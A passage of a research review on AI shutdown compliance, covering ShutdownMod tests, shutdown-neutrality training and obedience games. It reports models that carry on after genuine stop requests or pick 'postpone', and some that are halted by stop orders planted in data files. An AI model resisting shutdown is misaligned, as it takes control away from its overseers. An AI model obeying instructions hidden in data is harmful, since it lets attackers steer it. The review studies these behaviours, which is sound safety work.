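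An earlier round used only the first two collections, and the stop request came as plain text with no signature to check. The researchers also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read, which it should have ignored. The table shows how often each model failed to comply with genuine requests and how many hidden requests stopped it.

| Model | SWE-bench, with signature | Terminal-Bench, with signature | SWE-chat, with signature | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped by hidden requests |
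|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that readily obeys genuine requests tends to obey planted ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored its operator, but a line planted in a data file could usually stop it. Fable 5 almost never obeyed planted requests, but it carried on after nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. The signed version also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check, so the signature may not fully explain the lower rates.

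A shutdown request planted in data, like lightning, has nothing to do with what the operator wants. The hidden requests all used the same wording, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. The models complied 96.9 per cent of the time when they received those words directly on Terminal-Bench, but stopped in 64 of 224 runs, or 29 per cent, when the words were hidden in data. The source of an order therefore affects whether the models comply, though much more for some models than for others.

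On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request's signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some non-compliant responses may be less defiant than they sound. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat ones that the researchers labelled, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but selected "postpone" instead of "stop".

The models' explanations varied with the task. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22 per cent gave priority to the task. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. An order to stop, with a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget, sometimes made the agent hurry to finish instead. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues do not treat such statements as proof of a model's motives.

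On all three collections, the models complied most often when the request said the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. The game would predict this, since the message is direct evidence that carrying on is worth nothing. But an agent that cared only about finishing its task would also stop once the task was cancelled. The overseer's halt gave no reason, yet non-compliance on SWE-chat was almost as low (0.4 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for the cancellation message).

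Biyani and colleagues warn that an agent could pass all their tests and still manipulate its operator into never asking it to stop. The tests also cover only software work and only goals given in the model's instructions. Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models judged the benchmark transcripts very likely to be tests, scoring them about 0.95 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the SWE-chat transcripts 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use.

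### Training agents to be neutral about when they stop

Other experiments try to train acceptance of shutdown into an agent. Most of them test Thornley's proposal that an agent should have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where one square holds a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times and cannot remember its earlier runs. In run number i, its reward for a coin worth c is

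λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third, c/m is multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, for a short one. Alternating would be best, but the agent cannot remember its last choice, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and his co-authors prove that every optimal policy under this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible whichever it picks.

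Neutrality is measured by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it picked.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Thornley's | 0.99 | 0.90 |

To divide by m, designers must know how much an agent could achieve in a run of each length, which they rarely would outside a grid. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division in a further test and made one length worth more than the other. Neutrality, measured as entropy, stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length was worth more than ten times the other. At 0.5, an agent still chooses one length about 89 per cent of the time, so it is far from indifferent. The researchers argue that even this little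 randomness would probably be enough.

Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, which they trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 with new layouts. Neutrality on the new grids was about 0.75, and the agents collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the available coins than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

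They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs. On new kinds of task, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5 to 49 per cent, and Llama's from 79 to 50. In the next and more important test, the models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every given length, as in Thornley's example of the paperclip maker. This raised the expected score, but a neutral agent should never do it, because it does worse at every length.

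| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The training had included no gambles of this kind, so the change is evidence that neutrality can carry over to new situations. But the theory requires an agent that never accepts a lower score to influence shutdown, and a model that draws its answers at random from these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Llama also generalised too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length. In an earlier version with a still smaller model, the model could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

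There is less evidence for the other designs. Thornley and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent related to Q-learning allowed interruptions, as the theory of safe interruptibility predicts, while an agent trained by a policy-gradient method learned to resist them. That is a bad sign for language models, since their reinforcement learning usually relies on policy-gradient methods. Hudson tested his corrigibility transformation in grids and on a language model writing code to pass a series of tests. It worked in both, but he told the language model its transformed goal, so that result depends on the model following instructions and does not show that training can instil the goal.

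### What these tests leave out of the game

None of the language models in these experiments has an explicit belief about what an action is worth to the operator, or an estimate of how often she errs. Benavoli and colleagues gave their simulated agents such beliefs. A language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text, so when Qwen gives a 30 per cent probability to the answer "influence shutdown", this doesn't mean that it is 30 per cent unsure what anyone wants. Thornley and colleagues add that the off-switch approach needs an agent whose goal is to maximise the user's utility, and that building one seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

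The order of moves also differs. In the game, the agent decides whether to leave the operator a working switch, and once she presses it, the agent has no further choice. In ShutdownMod, the model receives the request first and then decides whether to obey. The test therefore measures compliance, which the game assumes, but doesn't test whether the model would leave the operator a working switch, which is the decision the game studies.

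The decision to allow shutdown may not be the model's. *The Law of Stop* notes that a model's output becomes an action only when a program carries it out. Unlike the agent in the game, which can always bypass the operator, a deployed agent can do so only if the program around it has the necessary permissions. Designers can withhold those permissions regardless of what the model would calculate about its operator.

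### Orders that cost something or rest on a mistake

None of these shutdown tests varies how competent the operator seems or whether her order is well founded, and possibly no published test does. The closest experiment is in *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026), which put twelve language models through two 15-round games involving marshmallows, in which a user orders the model to do something that lowers the model's stated payoff.

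- In one game, the model can take one marshmallow now or receive two at the end. The user orders it to take.
- In the other, it can start taking one marshmallow per round, for up to 15 in total, or receive three at the end. The user orders it not to take.

Seven models mostly followed both orders, and in 265 of their 268 compliant trials the model's first explanation mentioned the instruction. They behaved more like an agent that ranks obedience above its task than one that treats an order as evidence about what is best. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini defied both orders in nearly every trial. Opus 4.6 often described the order not to take as a test or an attempt at manipulation. The order did not change its behavior, just as it would not change the behavior of an agent in the game that is certain what its action is worth.

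In all 20 trials of each game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take and obeyed the order to hold back. Obeying the second order meant losing up to 12 marshmallows, while obeying the first would have meant losing one, so the size of the loss cannot explain the difference. These two models come closest to the robot that refuses harmful commands but never interferes with its off switch. The behaviour changed in a single release, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which Bühler and colleagues read as a sign that developers can design such behaviour. However, the stakes were imaginary, and the models only had to write "take" or "wait".

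Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, study human interventions that are plainly mistaken. In each of their benchmark's 365 tasks, an agent first completes its work correctly. A follow-up message then blames that work for a later failure, and the agent has no access to the facts that would clear it. Agents that accept the blame can damage correct work, which shows how deferring to a mistaken operator can do harm. However, the operator in these tasks asks for repairs, not a shutdown. The same model also behaved differently in different agent programs.

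### An experiment that would test the game

A proper test would show the model an operator's record, then let it choose between going ahead and giving her a chance to stop it. The record should list needless presses of the off switch separately from missed ones. One operator could be the lax Harriet, who missed nine bad bookings in ten. Robbie still did slightly better by asking her (10.8) than by booking at once (10). The other operator could stop every bad booking and, at random, 60 per cent of the good ones. She would be wrong as often as Harriet, but waiting for her would be worth only 7.2.

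A model that reasons as the game assumes would wait for the lax operator and bypass the cautious one. A model that responded only to how often an operator is wrong would treat the two alike, but would wait less for both as their error rates rose. A model with a fixed habit of obedience would wait for both, however often they were wrong. The experimenters would also need to ask the model what it thinks the booking is worth and how much it trusts each operator, because a model that misjudges either could apply the right rule and still make the wrong choice.

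The operator's authority would have to stay the same throughout the experiment, because a model may mistake a careless operator for an impostor. Many of the refusals on Terminal-Bench expressed that kind of suspicion. A signature check like ShutdownMod's would help to distinguish the two. The experiment would also have to be large if models rarely bypass any operator. Distinguishing a 1 per cent rate from a 2 per cent rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 independent trials for each operator.
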